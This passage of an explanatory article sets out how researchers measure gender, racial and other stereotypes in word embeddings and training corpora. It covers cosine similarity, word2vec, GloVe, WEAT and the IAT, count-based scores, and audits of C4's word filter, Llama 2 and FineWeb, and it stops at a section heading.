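# Measuring social stereotypes and skewed representation in word embeddings and training corpora over time

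## Word vectors, stereotypes and the kinds of harm at issue

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes these lists from a corpus, a body of text collected for study or for training a model, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Web search and document classification have both relied on word vectors. People's writing links social groups to particular jobs, traits and feelings, and the vectors preserve many of those links. Since about 2016 researchers have measured these links by scoring how close the words for a group are to the words for an occupation or a trait. They compare the scores with employment figures, with psychological tests and across decades.

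In this field, a stereotype is a widely shared association between a social group and an attribute, such as women and nursing. Skewed representation is a difference between how often, or in what roles, a group appears in text and a stated reference, such as its share of the workforce. Whether a corpus is skewed therefore depends on the reference. If a seventh of the engineers in a corpus were women, the corpus would be skewed relative to the general population but might still be accurate about the profession.

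### From contexts to numbers

In the 1950s the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the word "ongchoi" in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. A reader who sees "ongchoi" near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", words that also appear near "spinach" and "chard", will guess that it is a leafy green.

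A computer can make the same guess by counting. For each word, it records how often every other word appears within, say, four words on either side, which is called co-occurrence. The resulting row of counts is already a vector. In a Wikipedia corpus that Jurafsky and Martin use, "pie" appears 442 times near "cherry" and 5 times near "information", while "computer" appears 2 times near "cherry" and 3,325 times near "information".

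The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it removes the advantage that frequent words would otherwise get from their large counts. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. From counts of "pie", "data" and "computer" alone, Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

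An invented corpus with only two context words, "ward" and "engine", shows how a group word and an occupation come together. Suppose the counts are these:

| | near "ward" | near "engine" | length |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| he | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| nurse | 12 | 5 | 13 |

The cosine of "nurse" and "she" is (12 × 4 + 5 × 3) / (13 × 5) = 63/65, or about 0.97. For "nurse" and "he" it is (12 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 65 = 56/65, or about 0.86. The difference, 0.11, is a simple association score, which measures how much closer a word lies to one group than to another.

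"Nurse" and "she" can have similar word vectors even if no sentence in this corpus contains both words or states that nurses are women. "She left the ward at noon" and "The nurse left the ward at noon" are enough, because each puts its subject within four words of "ward". Jurafsky and Martin call this second-order co-occurrence, where two words have similar neighbours, as distinct from first-order co-occurrence, where the words are neighbours themselves. The width of the window affects which kind of similarity the vectors capture. With two words on either side, the nearest words to "Hogwarts" were the names of other fictional schools; with five, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". A wide window may therefore place a group and an occupation close together merely because they appear in the same stories.

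### word2vec and GloVe

Raw count vectors are unwieldy because they have one entry for each word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most entries are zero. They also have separate, unrelated entries for synonymous context words such as "car" and "automobile". The embeddings in common use are shorter, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, and a program learns them instead of copying them from a table of counts.

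word2vec, the software that made the approach popular, came from Google. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two versions. One predicts a word from the words around it. The other, skip-gram, takes a word and predicts its neighbours. Predicting over a whole vocabulary is expensive, and *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), a follow-up from the same group, replaced that task with a cheaper one called negative sampling: telling real neighbours from randomly drawn words.

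Take the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam". The program keeps two vectors for every word, one for its role as the centre word and one for its role as a neighbour, and all of them start out random. It takes the dot product of the centre vector w for "apricot" and the neighbour vector c for "jam", and turns the result into a probability that "jam" is a real neighbour:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

A dot product of zero gives a probability of one half. Since "jam" did occur there, the program adds a small multiple of (1 − P)c to w, which moves "apricot" towards "jam". Then it draws a few random words, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix", and for each one subtracts a small multiple of Pc from w, which moves "apricot" away from that word. It adjusts the neighbour vectors in the same way. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the program can read from the text which words occur near each other.

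*An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes how these small steps, repeated over a large corpus, make the vectors of words with similar contexts converge. The vectors for "nurse" and "she" both move towards the neighbour vectors of "ward", "patient" and "shift", and therefore towards each other.

GloVe starts from the other end: it counts co-occurrences across the whole corpus first and then fits vectors to the counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivated the design with "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (roughly, words), "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio stayed close to 1. The ratio thus picks out what distinguishes the two words and cancels what they share. To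 build such ratios into the vectors, GloVe looks for numbers that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ is how often word j appears near word i, w and c are again the two kinds of vector, and b and d are adjustments for each word. The program minimises the squared error, with a weight of (X/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and a weight of 1 above that. Rare pairs, whose counts are noisy, therefore matter less, and pairs that never occur together drop out.

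The algebra for "ice" and "steam" also applies to "she" and "he", so the difference between their vectors reflects which context words are more likely to appear near one pronoun than the other. This is why a "gender direction", a line from male words to female words, can serve as a measuring scale.

The two methods are more alike than their procedures suggest. Jurafsky and Martin note that word2vec, too, can be understood as fitting a weighted table of co-occurrence counts. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) compared the gender associations of occupation words in GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, with those in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.88, although both the algorithm and the corpus differed. They use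 vectors instead of the counts because, they say, compression into a few hundred dimensions strengthens a signal that raw co-occurrence shows only weakly.

Both methods produce static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. The name "Will" and the verb "will" share a vector, and when Caliskan-Islam and colleagues studied first names, they discarded the 20% whose vectors looked least like names. Contextual embeddings, which language models such as BERT compute, give a word a different vector in each sentence. A static vector summarises how a whole corpus uses a word, which makes it convenient for studying the corpus.

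### Three things people call bias

In machine learning, "bias" can simply mean prior information, which any system needs in order to learn. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use the word this way and reserve "prejudice" for harmful biases. By their definition, word vectors that place flowers closer than insects to pleasant words are biased, but this bias is harmless.

Some of what is called bias in word vectors is accurate information about the world. The same researchers scored 50 occupation words by how close they were to female versus male words. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 US labour statistics.

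A stereotype that exaggerates the facts is harder to detect. Suppose women hold 60% of the posts in some occupation and the text treats it as almost wholly female. A high correlation between embedding scores and workforce shares would not reveal this, because correlation ignores scale. The scores could exaggerate every gap in the workforce and still correlate perfectly with the real figures. Cosines also have no natural unit, so a score of 0.11 can't be read as 11%. To show an excess, a researcher has to state a reference and convert the scores into the same terms.

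People also call a system biased when it treats groups unequally. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a program that rates film reviews by adding up how close each word is to pleasant and unpleasant words. In the vectors they tested, European American names were closer to the pleasant words than African American names were, so changing only the name in a review from one group to the other would change its rating.

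Even accurate statistics can lead to unequal treatment. If most programmers are men, a search tool that ranks candidates by closeness to "programmer" may place a qualified woman lower because of that fact. An exaggerated stereotype in a file causes no unequal treatment if no system uses the file. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that prejudice is "identifiable only by its negative consequences", so no algorithm can identify it unaided. That seems right about harm, but researchers can check for exaggeration by comparing stereotypes with statistics.

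### The Implicit Association Test

Psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to measure associations in people through their reaction times. The later Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is modeled on the IAT but uses cosines between word vectors instead of reaction times.

A person taking the IAT sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share the left key, and insects and unpleasant words share the right. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words, and flowers with unpleasant words. Most people are slower in the second arrangement, and researchers treat the difference in speed as a measure of the strength of the association. The original flower experiment had 32 participants and found an effect size of 1.35. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8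 large. Other versions replace the flowers and insects with names typical of two ethnic groups, or pair male and female names with words for career and family.

Researchers agree that these differences in speed occur but disagree about what they reveal about the person taking the test. The test was originally meant to measure how individuals differ, and *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* counts more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles that have used it. Schimmack (2021) argues in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* that it fails at that purpose, because a statistical comparison with other measures of the same attitudes gave no evidence that the test captures anything specifically implicit. *Pressured to be proud?* cites the psychologists Bertram Gawronski and Olivier Corneille, who similarly find no evidence that such measures reach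 attitudes people are unaware of.

IAT scores are also weak predictors of other outcomes. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* related them to 250 outcome measures and found an average correlation of 0.079, equivalent to less than 1% of the variation. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* reports wide margins of error around a single person's score on all six measures it examined, although the IAT and its variants did better than some of the others. Greenwald and his colleagues reply that statistically small effects can have large social consequences. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* sets out that reply but still advises against using the test to label anyone as implicitly racist or sexist.

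*Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* describes a "bias of crowds" model, whose supporters point out that average IAT scores for US states are more stable than the scores of individuals. They infer that the test reflects something about people's surroundings, while other researchers maintain that it measures individuals. Critics have also long objected that the IAT may pick up knowledge of a culture's stereotypes rather than belief in them. This would be a serious flaw in a test of individuals, but not in a test of a corpus, which is meant to measure the culture's stereotypes.

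The case against using the IAT to diagnose individuals therefore does not invalidate the vector version, but it does limit what agreement between the two can establish. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the published version of the 2016 study, reproduced a range of IAT findings from web text. This is good evidence that the associations exist in the language, but poor evidence about what any writer or reader believes. The two tests' effect sizes are also not comparable, because the IAT's reflects variation among people, while the vector test's is calculated from words alone.

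### Harms, measures and purposes

Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed or left out. A system that links African American names with unpleasant words does this kind of harm, even if nobody loses money. Allocative harm occurs when a system gives a group less of some good, such as credit or job interviews. In a field experiment described by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Employers were 50% more likely to offer an interview to applicants with European American names. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a hiring search built on embeddings could produce a similar result by ranking documents that contain women's names lower.

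Measures can also be intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic measure, such as the 0.11 in the nurse example, scores a model's internal representations. An extrinsic measure scores what the model does in a task, for instance whether a résumé drops in a ranking when only the name changes. Intrinsic measures are easy to compute because they need only the vectors and some word lists, which contain words chosen to represent a group or a concept. But a hiring tool has many other parts, which may weaken an association in the vectors, strengthen it or never use it.

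Engineers can use these measurements to audit systems for harmful associations, and social scientists can use them as evidence about the society that produced the text. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) offers a method for both purposes, which lists an embedding's associations automatically, without requiring anyone to name the stereotype in advance. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, focus on the second purpose. They built an embedding from South African newspaper articles that mention foreigners and listed the 20 words nearest to "foreigners". These words concerned violence, xenophobia, legality and asylum, and did not include "travel", "exotic" or "food". Embeddings can also be used to study the associations of writers who are long dead, whom psychologists cannot test.

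An auditor needs the vectors that the system under audit uses, and it hardly matters whose opinions the corpus represents. A social scientist needs to know who wrote the text, which is hard to establish for web text. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues caution that theirs represents no single population and may be disproportionately American. An auditor who finds a harmful association will often want to remove it from the vectors, but a historian needs to keep it as evidence.

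## Counting people and associations in training text

An auditor or a historian can also count words in the text instead of using vectors. Counts measure how often a group appears, which cosine similarity mostly doesn't show. They are easy to check, since anyone can read the sentences that were counted.

An auditor first chooses word lists, such as "she", "her" and "woman" for women and job titles for occupations. A program then searches the text for these words and counts either their occurrences or the sentences or documents that contain them. Finally, the auditor compares the counts with a reference, such as an even split between women and men.

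The unit of counting can change the result. If a program counts documents, a novel with 500 uses of "he" and a single "she" counts once for each pronoun. If it counts pairs of words within a sentence, it misses the link between "nurse" and "she" in "The nurse came in. She was tired." Counting pairs within whole documents would catch that link, but it would also link the nurse to everyone else in the story.

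### Scoring an association from counts

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Here P(x, y) is the share of sentences that contain both words, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that contain each word. If the words are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each additional point means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

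In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, "he" appears in 100,000 and "she" in 50,000. "Engineer" and "nurse" each appear in 1,000 sentences, so by chance alone each would be expected to appear with "he" in 100 sentences and with "she" in 50.

| | with "he" | with "she" | PMI with "he" | PMI with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| nurse | 100 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

"Engineer" appears with "he" twice as often as with "she", yet its PMI is 0 with both, because the whole corpus mentions "he" twice as often. PMI measures associations relative to word frequencies in the corpus itself, so it can show that nurses are described as female more often than people in the rest of the text, but not that the text as a whole underrepresents women.

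PMI is also erratic for rare words. If two words each occur once in this corpus, and in the same sentence, their PMI is about 20. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an early open training corpus, dealt with rare words by taking the difference between each word's rates of co-occurrence with "he" and with "she" and weighting it by the square root of the word's frequency. "Military" and "criminal" leaned strongly towards "he", and "little" and "married" towards "she".

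The stereotypical association score uses an outside reference instead. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, apply it to occupations. For each occupation, they add up the female words and the male words in all the texts that mention it, and turn the totals into shares:

P(female) = C(female) / (C(female) + C(male))

They then compute the total variation distance between these observed shares P and the reference shares R:

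TVD = ½ ( |P(female) − R(female)| + |P(male) − R(male)| )

The score for a corpus is the average of this distance over all occupations. With two groups, the two terms in the brackets are equal, so the distance is the gap between the observed share of women and the reference share.

Suppose a program finds 30 female and 70 male words near an occupation. The distance from an even split is ½(0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. The distance is 0.15 from a workforce that is 45% women and 0.10 from one that is 20% women. In the last case, the female share is higher in the text than in the workforce. Because the distance has no sign, readers also need the observed shares to see whether women are overrepresented or underrepresented.

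If a text mentions women and men equally often near an occupation whose workforce is 85% women, it scores 0 when compared with an even split and 0.35 when compared with the workforce. In the open corpus Dolma, healthcare support jobs scored only 0.01 because the text near them mentioned women and men almost equally often, which does not mean it matched the workforce.

An even split between women and men is a sensible baseline for someone who wants children to read about both in every job. Checking whether text exaggerates real differences requires workforce figures, and researchers have to choose which country and year to use. Web text comes from many countries and years, while most studies use current US statistics. Job titles also don't always match the official categories. For example, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares "scientist" with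 the entire US category of life, physical and social science occupations.

### School textbooks from 34 countries

Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, counted gendered words in 1,255 English-language textbooks from 34 countries, a total of 37.2 million words. Between 2020 and 2022 they visited the website of every education ministry in the world and downloaded any learning materials in English. They added books from other sites for large countries where English is an official language. This convenience sample may differ from what children in each country read.

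Their lists contained 68 male and 68 female nouns and pronouns. The books had 178,142 male words and 82,113 female ones, so 32% of the gendered words were female. Male words outnumbered female words in 28 of the 34 countries. Among subjects, home economics had the highest share of female words, and religious studies and the humanities had the lowest. Female words made up 40% of the gendered words for children and 36% of those for adults.

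The researchers also computed the female share of gendered words in each book, adjusting for subject, grade and length. Afghanistan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and South Sudan ranked lowest on this measure, with fewer than one in three gendered words female. The overall figure of 32% is also below one in three, probably because longer books count for more in a simple total and had a smaller share of female words.

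For occupations, Crawfurd and colleagues counted one co-occurrence each time a job title and a gendered word appeared in the same sentence. They dropped sentences that contained both male and female words, and treated "salesman" as "man" plus "salesperson". Among the 20 most common occupations, only "nurse" and "domestic help" appeared more often with female words than with male words.

That result is weaker evidence of occupational stereotypes than it looks. Since 68% of the gendered words were male, most jobs would have appeared mainly with male words even if the books had assigned men and women to jobs at random. The same problem affects comparisons between regions, because South Asian books mention women less in general than books from Australia, the UK and the US. Of the 15 most common occupations, 14 leaned male in the South Asian books, while 6 were about even or leaned female in the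 books from the other three countries.

The adjectives are more informative because those used for women differ in kind from those used for men. The researchers used a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find which adjectives describe which people. "Married", "beautiful" and "quiet" were among the adjectives most associated with female characters, and "powerful", "rich" and "wise" were among those most associated with male characters. But the differences were small when averaged over all the adjectives and verbs. Words used for male characters scored 0.08 standard deviations higher on ratings of dominance, and female and male words were each the subject of the sentence about 70% of the time.

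Countries with stronger legal rights for women had a higher share of female words in their books. When an index of those rights was one standard deviation higher, the female share was 5 to 6 percentage points higher. The researchers treat this as a check on the validity of their counts, since causation could run either way.

### C4 and the word filter

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provided some of the first documentation of a web-scale training corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). C4 contains 365 million documents from a single snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers had used C4 to train T5, then one of the largest English language models.

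They also measured sentiment by counting the positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Positive words made up 73.2% of these words in the "Jewish" paragraphs and 65.7% in the "Arab" paragraphs. This gap of 7.5 points shrank to 4.5 in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. A figure for a whole web corpus therefore averages over sources that portray the same group quite differently.

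The best-known finding about C4 concerns the text removed from it. To filter out offensive material, the corpus's creators deleted every document that contained any word on a blocklist. The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step to identify the deleted documents, then sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

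They then used PMI to measure how strongly deletion was associated with mentions of social groups, with "the document mentions this group" as x and "the filter deletes the document" as y. If a filter deletes 8% of all documents but 32% of those that mention some group, the PMI is log₂(0.32/0.08) = 2. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest scores. The researchers read a small sample of the deleted documents and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. The filter often deleted the kind of page it was meant to delete, but it also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

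To find out whose writing the filter removed, the researchers used a classifier that estimates a text's dialect. Its developers had trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race and ethnicity.

| Most likely dialect | Share of documents deleted |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

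In the finished corpus, the classifier assigned 97.8% of documents to White-aligned English and 0.07% to African American English.

A later audit qualifies both of these results. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on 12 open corpora and asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for the dialect, to check 1,054 texts from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of the deleted pages that Dodge and colleagues attributed to the dialect were probably of this kind. Even so, a separate detector of grammatical features, such as "he running" for "he is running", showed that the word filter made every such feature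 rarer.

The filter also accounts for only a small part of the shortage. Without it, African American Language would still have made up 0.11% of C4, according to Deas and colleagues. Most of the shortage must come from the web pages that Common Crawl collected or from other cleaning steps. The size of the shortage again depends on the reference. The researchers use the US population, but not all African Americans speak the dialect, and those who do may not use it when they write for the web.

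### Llama 2, FineWeb and later filters

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of the same name, explains that the company did no additional filtering of the training data, partly to avoid "accidental demographic erasure". The paper instead reports counts of pronouns and identity terms.

About 75% of the English documents contained a form of "he", "she" or "they". Of these, 51% contained a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she", or 38% and 21% of all documents. The order was reversed for identity terms. Among documents with any term for gender or sex, 50% contained "female" and 39% "male". The paper suggests that this reflects markedness, the habit of naming a trait only when it seems unusual. For example, a writer may call a woman a "female engineer" but a man an "engineer". A high count for an identity term can therefore be a sign that writers treat the group as an exception.

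FineWeb, a newer open corpus, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) briefly audits the corpus and reports that "man" and "christian" were over-represented. It scored associations with TF-IDF, which gives higher scores to words frequent in some documents but rare elsewhere. The most skewed associations linked religions with dating. "Dating" scored 0.21 for "jewish", 0.19 for "christian" and 0.16 for "muslim", but only 0.01 for "atheist". These scores seem to reflect the number of religious dating sites on the web more than beliefs about religious people.

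The same team also released FineWeb-Edu, a subset that a classifier selected for educational value. The dating associations were weaker there, and "man" was instead associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy", as one might expect from pages on history and health. The selection also nearly eliminated African American Language, which Deas and colleagues found in about 1 in 3,000 documents in FineWeb and 1 in 110,000 in FineWeb-Edu. They tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

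Not every filter removes more text about minorities, though. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that filters based on similarity to favoured documents removed mentions of men most often. Quality filters also left most of the harmful sentences in place.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited the C4 blocklist and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. The blocklist flagged 61% of sentences that mention women and 47% of those that mention men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 77% and 49%. These percentages are high because the comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they show which groups the blocklist flags more often but not how much text about each group it would delete. A different list, made up of racist and misogynist slurs,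 flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for the filters in general. The two students agreed on whether to keep or remove a sentence 85% of the time.

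### What counting gets wrong

Most counting errors arise because a program matches words without identifying whom they refer to. Crawfurd and colleagues point out that the textbook audit would have recorded a male doctor in "he went to the doctor". Such errors tend to move the measured gender share of every occupation towards the corpus average. Suppose 90% of the nurses in some books are women, but half of the gendered words near "nurse" refer to other people, of whom 32% are female. The count would then give a female share of ½ × 90% + ½ × 32% = 61%. This understates the association, although the count could overstate it for a job whose clients are mostly of one sex. A classifier can instead label the gender of the person with the job, as a 2026 audit of the training set Dolci does, but it may rely on stereotypes when the sentence is unclear.

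Counting names includes people whom nouns and pronouns miss, but programs identify names poorly. When Crawfurd and colleagues checked their software on five books, only 70% of the words it marked as names were names (78% for male names and 65% for female names). They therefore left names out of their main counts. Including them would have raised the female share from 32% to 36%, but some of the increase would have been ordinary words mislabeled as women's names.

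Names are an even less reliable guide to ethnicity. A list of typically African American names misses Black Americans whose names are also common among white Americans. It may also match words that don't refer to Black Americans. Many Black Americans have the surname Washington, for example, but in most text "Washington" means a city, a state or a president. Stranisci and colleagues looked up named people in Wikidata, a public database, to find their gender and country of birth. This avoids guessing from the name, but it covers only people prominent enough to have an entry, and country of birth doesn't establish a person's ethnicity.

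Server location is a similar proxy. Dodge and colleagues used it to estimate that 51% of the pages in C4 came from the United States. This method counts a Nigerian blog on an American server as American. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) could infer a region from the web address for only 26% of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2. Even among their high-confidence labels, 41% matched the region declared in the page and 22% matched the server's location.

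Words with several senses complicate counting even when the list of terms is short. "Black", "white" and "straight" are identity terms, but "black" is also a colour and "straight" can describe a road. *Llama 2* leaves all three out of its rankings for this reason, which is sensible but affects the results. "European" ranked first among the terms for race and ethnicity with "black" and "white" excluded, and the five most common terms for sexual orientation all referred to LGBTQ people with "straight" excluded.

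The choice of synonyms also matters. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, found that tweets about "old people" and tweets about "senior citizens" expressed different stereotypes. An audit that lists only one of these labels would miss part of how people write about the group.

Finally, counting with one list of male words and one of female words leaves out non-binary people. Adding "they" doesn't solve the problem, because the word usually refers to several people. In the Llama 2 data, "they" and its forms were more common than "he" or "she" and their forms, but the count doesn't distinguish references to one non-binary person from references to a group.

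## Scoring associations between word vectors

Phrase counts can mislead because of markedness, the tendency to state gender mainly when it is unexpected. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", so counting only those two phrases would suggest that most nurses are men. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "nurse" still lies closer to the female words in an embedding. Its vector reflects every context of the word, including sentences that state no gender.

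The cosine similarity between a single pair of word vectors is a noisy measure of association because many words have several meanings. Researchers therefore average over lists of words, which they do in several ways.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT compares two lists of target words, X and Y, by their similarity to two lists of attribute words, A and B. For example, X could contain career words and Y family words, with male words in A and female words in B. X and Y must be equally long. The test first gives each target word w a score:

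s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

With these lists, a positive score means that the word lies closer to the male words, and a negative score means that it lies closer to the female words. Suppose that two career words score 0.10 and 0.06, and two family words score −0.08 and −0.04. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y:

S = (0.10 + 0.06) − (−0.08 − 0.04) = 0.28

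A sum grows with the length of the lists, so researchers usually report an effect size instead:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of all the scores in X and Y)

The career words average 0.08 and the family words −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The mean of all four scores is 0.01, and they differ from it by 0.09, 0.05, −0.09 and −0.05. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0212. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of words) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.084. The effect size is 0.14 / 0.084, or about 1.67.

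That is close to the maximum, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give as 2.0. A test reaches it when all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share another. Using the sample standard deviation lowers the maximum slightly, to 1.73 for four words in total and 1.94 for sixteen.

WEAT's effect size divides the gap between the two lists by the spread of both lists together, which includes that gap. Cohen's d, the usual effect size in psychology, normally divides by the spread within each group and has no upper limit. In the example, the spread within each list is 0.028, so the conventional formula would give 0.14 / 0.028, or about 5. The labels "small", "medium" and "large" from psychology therefore don't apply to WEAT. The advice in a software manual on R-universe, a repository of packages for the statistical language R, that users can interpret the two effect sizes in the same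 way is misleading.

### Why a few words give a weak test

*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a large effect size can also be an accident of how the vectors are distributed. WEAT checks for this with a permutation test, which pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way and recalculates the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that produce a statistic at least as large as the original.

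Four words can be split in only six ways:

| Scores in the first list | Scores in the second list | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06 | −0.08, −0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.10, −0.04 | 0.06, −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.10, −0.08 | 0.06, −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.06, −0.04 | 0.10, −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.06, −0.08 | 0.10, −0.04 | −0.08 |
| −0.08, −0.04 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.28 |

Only the original split reaches 0.28, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest possible p-value with two words in each list, because the original split always counts as one of the six. With three words in each list there are 20 splits, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. With four words it is 1/70, and with eight it is 1/12,870. The formula that Caliskan and colleagues published counts only splits with a strictly greater statistic, which would give a p-value of 0 here. Their explanation of the formula also includes splits with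 an equal statistic, which is safer.

Long lists, by contrast, have too many splits to test them all. Two lists of 25 words have more than 100 trillion, so programs usually draw a random sample. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), for example, used a sample of 100,000.

A low p-value means that a random regrouping of these particular words would rarely separate them so well. It doesn't show that other career and family words would behave the same way. A researcher who picks the most stereotyped words will get a low p-value for that reason alone.

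### Ten tests on web text

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl text, the same vectors they used in their 2016 draft. The embedding has a 300-number vector for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens, and its co-occurrence counts use a ten-word window. The researchers had little room to tune the result because they used ready-made vectors and took their word lists from earlier psychological studies.

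In each row of the table, the first target list lay closer to the first attribute list.

| Target lists | Attribute lists | Words in each target list | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | < 10⁻⁷ |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 | < 10⁻⁷ |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | < 10⁻⁸ |
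| The same groups, names from the résumé experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | 1.50 | < 10⁻⁴ |
| The same groups, names from the résumé experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 | 1.28 | < 10⁻³ |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 | < 10⁻³ |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 8 | 1.24 | < 10⁻² |
| Mental, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.38 | < 10⁻² |
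| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | < 10⁻² |

The p-value depends on the length of the word lists as well as the effect size. The test of flowers and insects has the same effect size as the first test of résumé names, 1.50, but its p-value is about a thousand times lower because its lists have 25 words instead of 16. The test of gender and career has the largest effect size, but its p-value is unremarkable because it has only eight names on each side.

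The test of gender and career uses names as targets and career and family words as attributes, the reverse of the worked example above. Swapping the roles leaves the difference in means unchanged, since both versions average the same cosines. The effect size and the p-value change, because the spread and the permutations now come from the names. Two studies can therefore report different effect sizes for the same association in the same vectors.

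The names are a weak point. African American names were rarer in the corpus, so the researchers had to drop 18 of the original 50. They then removed 18 European American names at random to keep the lists equal. The male list includes "Bill", which is also the word for a draft law, and because the list has only eight names, one odd vector can affect the result.

It is also unclear what "unpleasant" measures. The original list includes "jail", "poverty" and "assault", so African American names might lie near it because web pages report on policing and deprivation, even if their writers feel no dislike. With the shorter lists, which consist mostly of general words such as "joy", "wonderful", "awful" and "nasty", the effect size for the résumé names fell only from 1.50 to 1.28, so the association evidently doesn't depend on the words for crime and poverty.

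Caliskan and colleagues write that they reproduced every stereotype they tested. They had selected Implicit Association Tests that concerned general social attitudes and came with usable word lists. Succeeding on all ten tests is impressive, but it doesn't show that an embedding would reproduce every stereotype.

### Comparing the vectors with facts

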